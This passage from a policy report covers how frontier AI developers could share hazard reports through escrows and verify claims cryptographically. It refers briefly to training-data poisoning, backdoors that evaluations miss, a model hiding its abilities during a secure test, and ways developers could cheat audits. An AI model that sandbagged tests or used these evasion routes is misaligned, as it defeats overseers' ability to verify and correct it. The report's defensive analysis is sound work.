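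4. Trigger. An agreed condition comes true, such as the arrival of a second report about the same supplier.
5. Release. The holder sends the reports to the recipients that the rules name, and to nobody else.

Other kinds of escrow have worked when enough people used them. At Yale in 2004, 773 people told an online escrow which classmates they had crushes on, and it matched 856 couples. In Nebraska, a program let each side of a lawsuit deposit a settlement offer. It settled only one case from 252 offers, apparently because the other side usually didn't deposit one. A pool of frontier developers would have perhaps three to six possible depositors, so the main concern is that deposits would go unmatched, as most did in Nebraska.

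### Three reports about one supplier

Suppose that developers A, B and C all buy web text from the same supplier. They use a holder that releases reports about a supplier once it has two that match, and only to developers that have deposited one. (The case and its figures are invented.)

In March, A finds 300 nearly identical documents that contain an odd phrase, and deposits a report. In May, B finds the same phrase and also deposits a report. C deposits its own report in June.

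| | Holder has | A learns | B learns | C learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March: A deposits | A's report | That no matching report exists yet, since nothing came back | Nothing | Nothing |
| May: B deposits | Two reports, which match | B's report | A's report | Nothing |
| June: C deposits | Three reports | C's report | C's report | Both earlier reports |

The supplier learns nothing until one of the developers contacts it. B did not know about A's report when it deposited its own, and C did not know about either, so the three reports are independent evidence. If A had gone public in March, people would have wondered whether B and C were only repeating A's claim.

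A also takes less risk this way. Suppose that making the accusation alone would cost A 20 million dollars in legal trouble and lost customers, but only 2 million if at least one other developer backs it up. A thinks that B and C each have an independent 50 percent chance of having seen the same thing, so there is a 25 percent chance that neither has. A's expected cost is

open disclosure: 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 2 = 6.5 million dollars;

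escrow: 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 million dollars.

If confirmation is worth 4 million to A, its expected benefit is 0.75 × 4 = 3 million whether A makes a deposit or speaks openly. That is enough to justify making a deposit but not speaking openly.

This protection can delay warnings. If A is right but nobody else has noticed, its report stays sealed while B and C keep buying poisoned text. Between May and June, the holder knew of two matching reports that would have helped C, but the rules kept it from telling C. The rules could require the holder to warn every member as soon as two reports match. C's later report would then no longer be independent, but while a hazard is still spreading, an early warning is surely more useful than a third independent report.

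### Choosing a release rule

Two matching reports is a low threshold, but a small pool may still rarely reach it. If each member has an independent 20 percent chance of noticing a hazard and always reports what it notices, the chances are:

| Pool | At least one member notices | At least two | At least three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three members | 49% | 10% | 0.8% |
| Six members | 74% | 34% | 10% |

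Ayres and Unkovic found a similar pattern when they simulated harassment by professors, most of whom had several victims. In their main case, each victim had a 10 percent chance of complaining directly. When an escrow was available, 15 percent of the victims who would otherwise have kept silent deposited reports, as did 5 percent of those who would have complained openly. With a trigger of two reports, the escrow raised the chance that a harasser would be investigated from 27.3 to 31.2 percent, although about three quarters of the deposited reports were never released. With a trigger of three, 97 percent were never released, and investigations were slightly rarer than with no escrow.

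The escrow also did slight harm, even with a trigger of two, when 70 percent of victims would have complained openly, because some of them used the escrow instead and their complaints were never released. Ayres and Unkovic chose many of their figures by informally asking professors and students, so the exact results mean little, but the same reasoning applies to AI developers. An escrow is most useful for hazards that developers currently keep quiet about. Developers that already warn each other about a type of attack could be worse off if they sent those warnings to an escrow instead.

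A release need not depend on other members' reports:

| Release rule | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A matching report from another member | Suspicions about something members share | A correct but lone report stays sealed |
| Three or more reports | Accusations that would do great damage if wrong | Small pools almost never get there |
| A fixed date | Flaws that a developer needs time to fix | Too slow for urgent hazards |
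| An incident | Finding out who knew what before a loss | The harm has already happened |
| Publication only of totals and averages | Following trends across the pool | Identifies no particular hazard |

Security researchers often use a date rule, giving a software maker about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. An incident rule resembles a method the economist Thomas Schelling described in 1971. At a Denver addiction clinic, a patient could write a letter confessing to cocaine use, which the clinic would mail if a random test came back positive. A doctor might address the letter to his licensing board. Similarly, a developer could leave its full security file sealed with a holder, which would open it to partners if a break-in spread to their systems. This gives the developer a reason to prevent break-ins, but someone has to decide whether a particular event counts.

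Even publishing only averages can reveal a lot in a small group. For the three developers with exposures of 10, 40 and 100 million dollars, the holder would publish an average of 50 million. The first developer can multiply that by three and subtract its own 10 million, which leaves 140 million for the other two. If the only possible values are 10, 40 and 100 million, one of them must have 40 million and the other 100 million, though the first developer cannot tell which is which. If any two members share their figures, they can calculate the third's exposure exactly.

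### How aviation collects reports

Aviation has had something close to an escrow for half a century. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had reported a similar close call to their company earlier, but airlines had no way to pass such information to each other (NASA, 2021). According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), said it didn't know what to do with United's report.

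In April 1976 NASA and the FAA started the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The FAA pays for the system, and NASA, which does not discipline pilots, runs it. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and drone crews among the people who send in reports.

NASA staff first screen each report. Under the FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D*, an older guide to the program, they send reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, with copies of both to the FAA and the names attached. They remove anything that could identify a person or company from other reports (NASA, 2021). They also issue alerts about urgent hazards and keep reports in a database for research.

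Reporters also get limited immunity. They must file within 10 days of the incident, according to the FAA, and must have had no violation in the previous five years, according to NASA. A pilot who meets the conditions can avoid a penalty even if the FAA learns of the mistake in some other way. The FAA also says it may not ask NASA for information that could reveal who was involved.

By September 2017, NASA had received more than 1,485,000 reports and issued over 6,350 alerts, or about one alert for every 234 reports. It received 94,302 reports in 2017.

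However, the reference article *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns that the reports are not a statistically valid sample, although people often treat them as one. People choose whether to report, and a pilot who fears a penalty has more reason to report than one who merely saw something odd. A pool could use a system like this to discover hazards but not to set each member's charges.

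Identities would also be harder to hide among AI developers. In aviation, thousands of crews fly the same routes in the same aircraft, so a report without names could have come from almost any of them. In a pool of six developers, a member that receives an anonymous report knows it came from one of the other five, and may well be able to identify which one from the first technical detail. A developer also has more to fear from rivals and courts than from a regulator, and immunity like the FAA's would not bind rivals or courts.

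### What the Frontier Model Forum does

The nearest arrangement among frontier developers is the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement. The forum launched in July 2023 with a mandate to build secure channels for safety information, and all its members had signed the agreement by March 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out three categories:

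- Vulnerabilities and exploitable flaws, such as jailbreaks and poisoned data.
- Threats, meaning attempts to gain access to a model or manipulate it without authorization. Members can share what they know about the attackers and their methods.
- "Capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or to act autonomously.

The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as the six participating members. SpaceX is not among them, so the main channel for warnings does not include both parties to a compute deal worth tens of billions of dollars.

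The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, lists security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols among the things members have shared. Members have also used the agreement to write guidance and build test data for biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve good or bad ends. The May brief says that sharing led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but gives no example that an outsider could check.

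In 2026 members also used the forum to counter model copying, or distillation, which threatens their profits more directly than most of the hazards on the list. Neither the February update nor the May brief describes this work. Companies that lose money to the same copiers have an obvious reason to share information about them, so this cooperation is weak evidence that they would tell each other about their own failures.

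As the forum describes the agreement, members share information with each other confidentially. This falls well short of an escrow, because no information is sealed and held until a trigger releases it. The agreement does limit how recipients may use the information. The brief lists nine permitted uses, all for safety or security, such as improving safeguards, testing models and preparing for incidents. These limits protect members against commercial misuse, but a member that reports its own weakness still reveals it to competitors immediately.

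The three categories also don't require members to share a record of their losses. A developer whose weights were stolen could describe the thief's methods under "threats" without saying that the theft succeeded. The forum has not published how many items members have shared, who contributed them, or what happens to a member that withholds information or breaks the rules on using it.

The forum wants voluntary sharing to stay separate from compulsory incident reports to governments. It argues in its brief that companies will share less if doing so can trigger a legal duty to report, and that near misses usually fit better in voluntary channels. The forum's members would benefit from narrow reporting duties, so this is partly a plea for lighter regulation. But experience in aviation supports the point about near misses, since pilots send NASA tens of thousands of reports a year under a promise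 of confidentiality. It also supports compulsory reporting, because NASA's system never replaced the duty to report accidents.

### Antitrust law and the neutral holder

Antitrust law gives developers another reason to use a neutral holder. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and rivals that swap confidential information may find it easier to coordinate on prices or release dates. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter developers from testing jointly, sharing information and pooling resources, even when doing so is clearly beneficial. A neutral holder can remove commercial details before passing information to a competitor.

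US agencies once gave companies fairly clear guidance on this. In policy statements on health care, last revised in 1996, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said they would not normally challenge exchanges of price and cost data that met certain conditions. A third party had to manage the exchange, and the data had to be more than three months old. Each published statistic had to draw on at least five contributors, with none supplying more than 25 percent of it, and had to be aggregated enough that nobody could identify an individual contributor's data. Companies in other industries also treated these conditions as a *safe harbor*.

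Frontier developers could barely have met the requirements that at least five companies contribute to a statistic and that none account for more than 25 percent of it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the three companies planning a standards authority, are too few. The Frontier Model Forum's six members are enough, but the 25 percent limit is tight for such a small group. If five developers reported the hours their agents had worked and the largest accounted for 40 percent of the total, the statistic would not meet the requirements.

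The three-month delay is a bigger obstacle. It would be acceptable for pooling average incident rates, but a warning about a break-in would arrive after the intruder had moved on. An exchange that missed the safe harbor was not illegal for that reason, but the companies had no advance assurance. The statements also dealt with prices and costs, not jailbreaks.

The Justice Department withdrew the statements in February 2023, and the Federal Trade Commission followed in July. Both agencies considered them outdated, and Justice Department officials argued that modern algorithms can make even old or pooled data useful for coordinating prices. Companies can no longer rely on a fixed number of contributors or age of data, and a court would usually weigh an exchange's harm to competition against its benefits.

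The National Cooperative Research and Production Act still offers some protection. It directs courts to weigh the benefits of joint research ventures, and it spares ventures that register from paying triple damages. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* calls the protection in such laws "partial". Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, is optimistic that policymakers already have the tools they need. Developers can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which tells them whether it currently intends to challenge a plan, but the letter does not stop a private plaintiff from suing.

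In September 2026, the companies disagreed about whether they needed a government waiver to discuss safety with each other. In his 12 September essay on slowing frontier development, Amodei wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Three days later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, said the company saw no need for a waiver to coordinate on safety with Anthropic and Google, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). He compared the work to cooperation among airlines. Altman took the same position, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

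Amodei and Lehane may both be right, because they had different things in mind. Amodei also hoped that the leading companies would agree to limit the rate of progress. Holland & Knight warn that a court could see such a deal as an agreement among competitors to restrict output, and Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, also thinks antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. Passing on a jailbreak or the name of a suspect data supplier doesn't restrict anyone's output, so Lehane's confidence seems reasonable for most of what an escrow would hold.

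Developers would still need to be careful about how they respond to released reports. If A, B and C each read the matched reports and separately decide to drop the supplier, they have probably done nothing wrong, but if they agree to drop it together, the supplier can accuse them of a group boycott. The holder should therefore circulate the evidence without recommending whom to buy from.

An unlawful exchange of information remains unlawful when it goes through a neutral holder. In September 2023, the Justice Department sued Agri Stats, a company that collected data from competing meat processors and circulated reports among them. The department alleged that this exchange itself harmed competition. A holder can therefore be sued over information it passes on.

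On 18 September, soon after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development and that this would make paid subscriptions less valuable. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's and Altman's comments about a waiver. Asking for legal protection in public therefore gave the plaintiffs material, although the suit concerns the pace of development, not the exchange of safety information.

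Congress could settle part of the antitrust question. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control over AI, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured an exemption in the annual defense bill earlier in the year. By mid-September, however, any AI proposal seemed unlikely to pass before the end of 2026. The exemption as described would cover a warning about an attack, but perhaps not a report about a supplier's careless record-keeping.

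Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and believe the companies can structure safety talks without one. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes similar resistance from lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies, who worry that an exemption would strengthen the largest developers. An escrow would answer some of this criticism if smaller developers could join it on equal terms and a regulator could inspect what the holder releases.

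### How an escrow can fail

A developer could abuse the matching rule by depositing a vague suspicion about every data supplier on the market. Whenever a rival reported a real problem, the two reports would match and the developer could read the rival's findings. Ayres and Unkovic want to stop depositors from withdrawing a report soon after making it, partly to prevent this. The holder could also refuse reports that don't include the suspicious documents themselves. A false report that passes this check can still do damage, because one mistaken report from somebody else would complete the match.

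Old reports can produce false matches even when they are honest. If the supplier removes the strange documents in April and B reports an unrelated problem a year later, a careless holder would treat the two reports as a match. Because frontier models change so quickly, a pool should probably let reports expire sooner than the one or two years for which Ayres and Unkovic would lock them in.

Sealing also disadvantages the accused, who has to rely on memory while the accuser has an account written at the time. Ayres and Unkovic suggest letting potential defendants deposit their own accounts. A data supplier could regularly deposit a dated record of what it sold and where it came from, which would help honest suppliers and give investigators a record to check.

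Courts are harder to guard against, because a promise of confidentiality does not normally allow a holder to ignore a valid court order. A plaintiff could therefore use a sealed report against the developer that deposited it, much as it could use a written warning from a rival. NASA cannot hand over names that it has already removed, but an escrow that introduces depositors to each other has to know who they are until the release. It would need either a law that protects deposits or encryption that keeps the holder from reading them.

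Who holds the reports also affects who is legally responsible for acting on them. US schools can have a duty to deal with harassment they should have known about. Ayres and Unkovic therefore recommend that the escrow holder be legally separate from the school, so that the school does not know about allegations still waiting for a match. The same separation would protect a pool's managers, but nobody with the power to fix a hazard would know about it while the report was sealed.

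A thief who broke into the holder's systems would find every member's most serious suspicions in one place. In the earlier example, A expects to gain 1.5 million dollars by depositing, and a leak of an unmatched report would cost it 20 million. A would still deposit if the chance of such a leak were below 30 percent, since 0.25 × 20 × 0.3 = 1.5. Any competent holder should be able to keep the risk below that, but the calculation covers only one report by one company. A list of unfixed flaws at six frontier developers would be worth far more to an attacker than A's report, so the holder should delete expired reports and keep the most dangerous technical details out of the deposit.

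Finally, the holder may favor whoever pays it. Ayres and Unkovic warn that a sponsoring school or employer may press the holder to search sealed reports for information the sponsor wants. Among developers, the holder might, less visibly, reject reports about its largest funder as insufficient. To make this harder, the rules could require written reasons for every rejection and let an outside auditor review them. The Frontier Model Forum would be an awkward choice of holder because it answers to the companies whose reports it would be judging.

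Aviation reduced the problem by having the FAA pay for the reporting system and NASA hold the reports. The US government has begun to build channels for AI that could play a similar role. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes "Gold Eagle", a White House clearinghouse for cybersecurity problems that AI discovers, and a bill from Senator Mark Warner that would create a voluntary system for reporting AI safety incidents. Developers would have little reason to report risks to either if prosecutors or regulators could read the reports, so a government holder would need a rule like the one that stops the FAA from asking NASA for names.

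## Technical proofs that keep secrets secret

An escrow works only if depositors trust its holder. Cryptography and secure hardware let a developer prove certain facts to its partners while it keeps the underlying records, models and figures to itself. Four tools do most of this work:

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | A record | A short fingerprint with a date | Nobody has changed the record since that date |
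| Secure hardware with attestation | A model and a test | A score and a statement signed by the chip | The named test ran on the named model and gave this score |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A hidden model, an input and a claim | A short proof | The claim is true of that model |
| Secure multi-party computation | One private figure from each member | A joint figure, such as a total | The joint figure follows from what the members entered |

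None of these tools checks whether the inputs are accurate or complete. A developer can commit to a log that omits half its incidents, or enter a false figure into a joint total, and the mathematics will still work.

### Fixing a record to a date

A *cryptographic commitment* relies on a hash function, a public calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string, or fingerprint. Changing one comma in the file gives a different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same fingerprint. A developer can publish the fingerprint of its loss record on 1 March and keep the record private. If it shows the record to an auditor in June, the auditor recalculates the fingerprint and compares it with the published one. If they match, the record has not changed since 1 March.

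A partner could guess that a short record reads "no incidents in February", calculate the fingerprint of that sentence and compare it with the developer's. To prevent this, the developer adds a long random number to the record before calculating its fingerprint, and reveals the number when it discloses the record.

A developer can use a *Merkle tree* to reveal one entry without revealing the rest. The developer takes the fingerprint of every entry, then combines the fingerprints in pairs and takes the fingerprint of each pair. It repeats this until one fingerprint is left, and publishes that one. Later it can reveal a single entry along with one neighboring fingerprint from each level, and a partner can use these to recalculate the top fingerprint and check that it matches the published one. A record with a million entries has about 20 levels, so at 32 bytes each the neighboring fingerprints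 take up about 640 bytes.

An *append-only log* chains commitments together. Each new entry includes the fingerprint of the log so far, so a change to an old entry alters every fingerprint after it. Web browsers use public logs of this kind to catch fraudulent website certificates. Partners still have to compare the latest fingerprint with each other, because a dishonest developer could show different partners different logs.

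A log like this could have settled whether OpenAI was slow to notice the Medicare intrusion or slow to report it, but only if its staff had logged the intrusion when they noticed it. A company that wants to delay can leave an incident out of the log until it is ready to disclose it. The log then proves that the entry is new, and the partners have to find out why it was not made earlier.

### Running a named test on a named model

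A *trusted execution environment* is a shielded part of a computer that encrypts its own memory, so even the machine's owner cannot read or alter what runs inside. The chip also provides *attestation*, a statement of which software it loaded, signed with a key that is supposed to be impossible to extract. If a company runs its models in a rival's data center, a trusted execution environment would protect the weights during use, when an ordinary chip has to decrypt them.

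Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used this hardware to let a developer and an auditor run a safety test without trusting each other:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test questions and the code that scores the answers.
2. The secure environment starts from published software, creates an encryption key, and signs a statement covering both.
3. The developer checks the statement and sends its model in encrypted form. The auditor does the same with the test, so neither sees what the other sent.
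4. The environment runs the test and outputs a single overall score.
5. It signs a second statement, which ties the score to the fingerprints of the model, code and questions, and publishes it in a public log.

A user who later talks to the model inside such an environment can also get evidence that it is the model with that score.

The prototype ran on Amazon's secure hardware with Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per weight so that it would fit. Schnabl and colleagues gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks and measured the cost:

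| Hardware | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Secure environment, ordinary processor | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Same number of processor cores, no secure environment | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| GPU, no secure environment | 202 | $0.12 |

The secure test cost about 48 times as much as one on a GPU. Security itself roughly doubled the cost, and the rest of the gap came from running a language model on an ordinary processor. Compressing the model also lowered its accuracy on general-knowledge questions from 58.9 percent to 51.4 percent. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to about five times on GPUs with a secure mode. In 2025 that mode could not span several GPUs, which is a serious obstacle for frontier models.

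The public log helps partners detect selective reporting, which ordinary test reports can conceal. If a developer runs a test ten times and shows its partners only the one pass, the log will still contain all ten signed results. The developer also cannot easily practice elsewhere, because it never sees the questions. But if a model hides its abilities during the test, its score will be misleading even though the result is genuine and signed.

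All of this also depends on the chip's manufacturer. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a study from the research organization RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) are skeptical of current hardware. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this type. Owners usually cannot repair a flaw in the silicon itself, and the study estimates that replacing 4 million Nvidia H100 chips would cost $120 billion. A pool could run the same test on chips from several manufacturers, which would make the score harder to fake. But it would also make the model easier to steal, since a thief would need to break only one manufacturer's chips.

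According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute ran confidential safety tests on secure hardware in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that works on privacy technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists more ambitious uses, such as proving that a developer did not train on a prohibited dataset or that a training run stayed below a limit. According to the paper, AI chips still need research and development before regulators could rely on them for these uses.

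### Proving a claim about a hidden model

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets one party prove to another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer can use one to show that a model it has committed to produced a particular answer, without revealing the weights. The guarantee rests on mathematics, so the other party doesn't have to trust a chip manufacturer.

Most of a language model's computation consists of adding up long lists of products. The *sumcheck protocol* lets a partner verify such a sum without redoing it. Suppose a developer has committed to the numbers 3, 5, 2 and 7 and claims they add up to 17.

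1. The developer adds the first pair, 3 + 5 = 8, and the second pair, 2 + 7 = 9. It sends the straight line 8 + *x*, which equals 8 at *x* = 0 and 9 at *x* = 1. The partner checks that 8 + 9 = 17.
2. The partner picks a random *x*, say 4, where the line equals 12. The developer now blends the two pairs at the same point: 3 + 4 × (2 − 3) = −1, and 5 + 4 × (7 − 5) = 13. It has to show that these two numbers add up to 12, which they do.
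3. The developer sends the line from −1 to 13, which is −1 + 14*y*. The partner picks another random number, say 10, where this line equals 139. The developer then uses its original commitment to prove that the four numbers, blended at *x* = 4 and *y* = 10, really give 139.

If the developer had claimed a total of 18, it would have needed a false line in step 1, such as one that equals 9 everywhere. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false line has the wrong value at nearly every *x* the partner might pick. The developer would then have to defend that wrong value in the next step, and would fail when the partner checked its answer against the commitment.

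Each round halves the list, so a million numbers take 20 rounds. Real systems do the arithmetic modulo a very large number, which leaves a cheating developer almost no chance of passing the check by luck. They also add random masking so that the partner does not learn intermediate values such as 8 and 9. For operations that are not sums, the developer proves that each input-output pair appears in a public table.

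Checking a finished proof usually takes seconds or less, but making one is slow. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, collected the speeds of recent systems:

| What the developer proves | Model | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|
| One pass through a text of 2,048 tokens | 13 billion parameters | 13 minutes |
| One step of fine-tuning with a small add-on (LoRA) | 3–13 billion | 2–4 minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step |
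| Generated text | GPT-2, 124 million | Up to 174 tokens a minute |
| Generated text | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 53 tokens a second |

The Gemma 4 figure, from a commercial system, works out to about 0.02 seconds per token, roughly 20 times faster than proofs for the 13-billion-parameter model. This ratio is rough because the systems used different hardware and security settings, but proofs of ordinary use no longer look hopelessly slow. Proofs of training still do, since at four minutes a step, a single GPU would need about four weeks to prove 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. They can also need a lot of memory. Xia and colleagues could not prove one fine-tuning job on a 13-billion-parameter model with a 40-gigabyte GPU and needed one with 80 gigabytes.

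*NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a model separately, which speeds up the work by letting many machines run at once. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the values passing between layers, and a partner checks that each layer's proof starts from the values the previous layer produced.

Developers can also make proofs faster by accepting less secrecy. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares its method with zkLLM, an earlier zero-knowledge system, on a model with 7 billion parameters. zkLLM took 388 seconds to make a proof. The newer method commits to the whole calculation in under 6 milliseconds, then reveals selected parts of it. Its proofs are larger, at 3.4 megabytes instead of 183 kilobytes, and they contain some of the model's weights. A developer might accept that for a few checks, but it would have to keep track of how much it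 had revealed.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for auditors that may be the most useful recent one for partners. The auditor first decides how to score the model, and the developer commits to its weights. The auditor then chooses the test texts, and the developer proves what score the committed model gets on them. The developer cannot train the model for the test because it sees the texts only after committing. With texts of 512 tokens, making the proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These times cover the model's main operations, not a complete audit.

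The score can measure several things a partner cares about, such as how readily a model refuses dangerous requests or whether it has memorized a particular document. It doesn't cover texts the auditor didn't think to choose, so it would miss a backdoor that only those texts trigger. Partners also need separate evidence that the developer uses the committed model.

### Adding up exposures without revealing them

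Sometimes partners need only a joint figure, such as the total exposure a pool should hold reserves for. *Secure multi-party computation* lets them calculate it without revealing their private inputs to each other or to a trusted third party. Xia and colleagues classify it as a method for confidentiality rather than verification.

Developers A, B and C have exposures of 10, 40 and 100 million dollars. They agree to count modulo 1,000, which means they add or subtract 1,000 until a result lies between 0 and 999. Each splits its figure into three shares. A picks 412 and 305 at random and makes the third share 293, so that the total is 1,010, which counts as 10. A keeps one share and sends one to each partner. B and C do the same.

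| | Share held by A | Share held by B | Share held by C | Sum modulo 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's exposure | 412 | 305 | 293 | 10 |
| B's exposure | 87 | 640 | 313 | 40 |
| C's exposure | 951 | 226 | 923 | 100 |
| Sum modulo 1,000 | 450 | 171 | 529 | 150 |

Each developer adds up the shares it holds and announces only the result, in the bottom row. The three results add up to 1,150, which counts as 150, the true total. (The developers have to choose a modulus larger than any total they might get, or an exposure of 1,150 million would also look like 150.)

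B has seen only one of A's shares, 305, which is equally consistent with every possible value of A's exposure. B can work out from the total that A and C have 110 million between them, but not how much each has. That combined figure may still reveal a lot when only a few values are possible, as with the published average in an escrow.

If B and C collude, they can subtract their own figures from the total to find A's exposure, 150 − 40 − 100 = 10. They can also rebuild A's shares. A announced 450, and B and C know they contributed 87 and 951 to that sum, so the share A kept must be 412. No better protocol would help, because B and C can calculate A's exposure from the total and their own figures alone. In a pool of six, all five other members would have to collude to work out one member's exposure.

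C can enter a false number just as easily. Suppose it enters 10 instead of 100 and splits it into 951, 226 and 833. The announced results become 450, 171 and 439, and the total is 60. Every sum is correct and the shares look as random as before. A pool that charged each member the average would collect 20 million from each, or 60 million in all, when the expected cost is 150 million.

C could also enter its true figure and cheat at the end. If it waits until A and B have announced 450 and 171, it can work out the real total and then announce a false result, 439, so that only C knows the real total. The members can prevent this by committing to their results before anyone reveals one. To deal with false inputs, they could require each member to commit to an audited loss record and prove in zero knowledge that its input matches the record. C would then have to falsify the record, which an auditor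 might notice.

The same family of methods could let developers compare lists of their suppliers and software, learning which ones they have in common without revealing the rest. This could reveal a shared weak point that none of them could find alone. Developers could also match reports about a supplier without an escrow holder reading them. These calculations are more complicated than a sum but have the same weakness, since a developer can leave a supplier off its list.

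### Proving what a model learned from

A partner worried about planted documents wants to know what data a model was trained on. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes an early method called *proof-of-learning*. The developer saves encrypted copies of the model during training and lists the data used between them. A verifier repeats the training between copies and rejects the proof if its result differs too much from the developer's. Developers may be unwilling to hand over so much information, and a dishonest one can try to construct a false training history that passes.

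*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) extended proof-of-learning to *proof-of-training-data*, meaning any procedure by which a developer convinces a verifier of what data a model was trained on. It added two checks. The developer commits in advance to the random seed for training, which makes it harder to fabricate a training history afterwards. The verifier also tests whether each saved copy of the model does unusually well on the data it supposedly saw last, because models briefly overfit to recent data. Together, the paper's checks caught every attack on proof-of-learning known at the time.

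Baker and colleagues point out that these defenses are rules of thumb, so someone may find a new attack. They also see a conflict between a random data order, which helps prevent spoofing, and training in which the model generates its own data as it learns. This is common in reinforcement learning, which frontier developers now use heavily.

Newer methods use zero-knowledge proofs. Some prove every step of fine-tuning. Xia and colleagues report one that takes 17 to 31 seconds per step and can combine the steps into a single certificate. Proving a full training run from scratch is still infeasible for large models. Liang and colleagues mention a system that needed about 15 minutes per training step for VGG-11, an image-recognition network that is very small by today's standards. Their own system avoids this problem by proving only how the finished model performs, so it does not answer the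 question about the data.

Even a perfect proof of which data a model was trained on would not show that the data was clean. An attack can need only 250 documents, and a developer could declare its full dataset in good faith without knowing they were there. A commitment to the dataset would still help if somebody discovered a planted phrase two years later. Each developer could check its old dataset and prove whether the phrase was there, and none could quietly remove it first.

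### What nobody declared

Suppose a developer has had 100 incidents but logged only 60. It can commit to the log, prove that the log has 60 entries, and enter 60 into the pool's joint total. Every proof is valid, even though 40 incidents are missing. The proofs show the log's *integrity* (nobody has altered it) but not its *completeness* (nothing is missing from it). Human auditors can search for unlogged incidents, but cryptography can only protect and verify records that somebody has entered.

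Baker and colleagues divide the verification of computing work into four questions: whether the declared work happened as described, whether it follows the rules, whether the declared sites did anything else, and whether there are undeclared sites. Commitments, attestation and proofs mainly help with the first two. A careful cheat will exploit whichever of the four the partners check worst. If the partners catch 99 percent of false declarations but only 30 percent of undeclared work, they will catch about 30 percent of careful cheats.

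The main proposed remedy is *compute accounting*, which tries to explain everything a site's chips did. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula for each customer of a cloud provider:

compute = peak operations per second × utilization × active seconds × number of chips.

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves. The provider adds up a customer's jobs and compares the total with the chip-hours it billed. Any chip-hours that the jobs don't account for need an explanation.

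Take an invented site with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, that run for 30 days at 40 percent utilization. They perform

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 × 100,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations.

If the declared jobs add up to 0.93 × 10²⁶ operations, about 10²⁵ are missing, which is enough for a large secret training run. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ operations as the threshold for presuming that a model carries systemic risk. But if the true utilization was 35 percent, the chips performed only 0.91 × 10²⁶ operations and nothing is missing. Baker and colleagues write that utilization varies from below 1 percent to around 90 percent depending on the work, the hardware and the software. Power meters and other sensors narrow the range, but a developer could also exaggerate its declared work to hide other work.

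Bills are a useful cross-check because they come from another company. They are less useful when a tenant pays a flat monthly fee for an entire site, as Anthropic does at Colossus 1, because the fee depends on the chips supplied, not how they are used. A developer can also divide a job among providers so that it looks small to each. *Near-Term Verification Methods* therefore predicts that providers will need a shared information platform. Anthropic's competitors would then pool their records of what it does.

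A more thorough remedy is to make the chips log everything they run. Baker and colleagues think hardware that starts only with approved software might stop an owner from deleting or withholding log entries. The hardware would need security features that the owner cannot disable without leaving traces, and Baker and colleagues doubt that current AI chips are secure enough.

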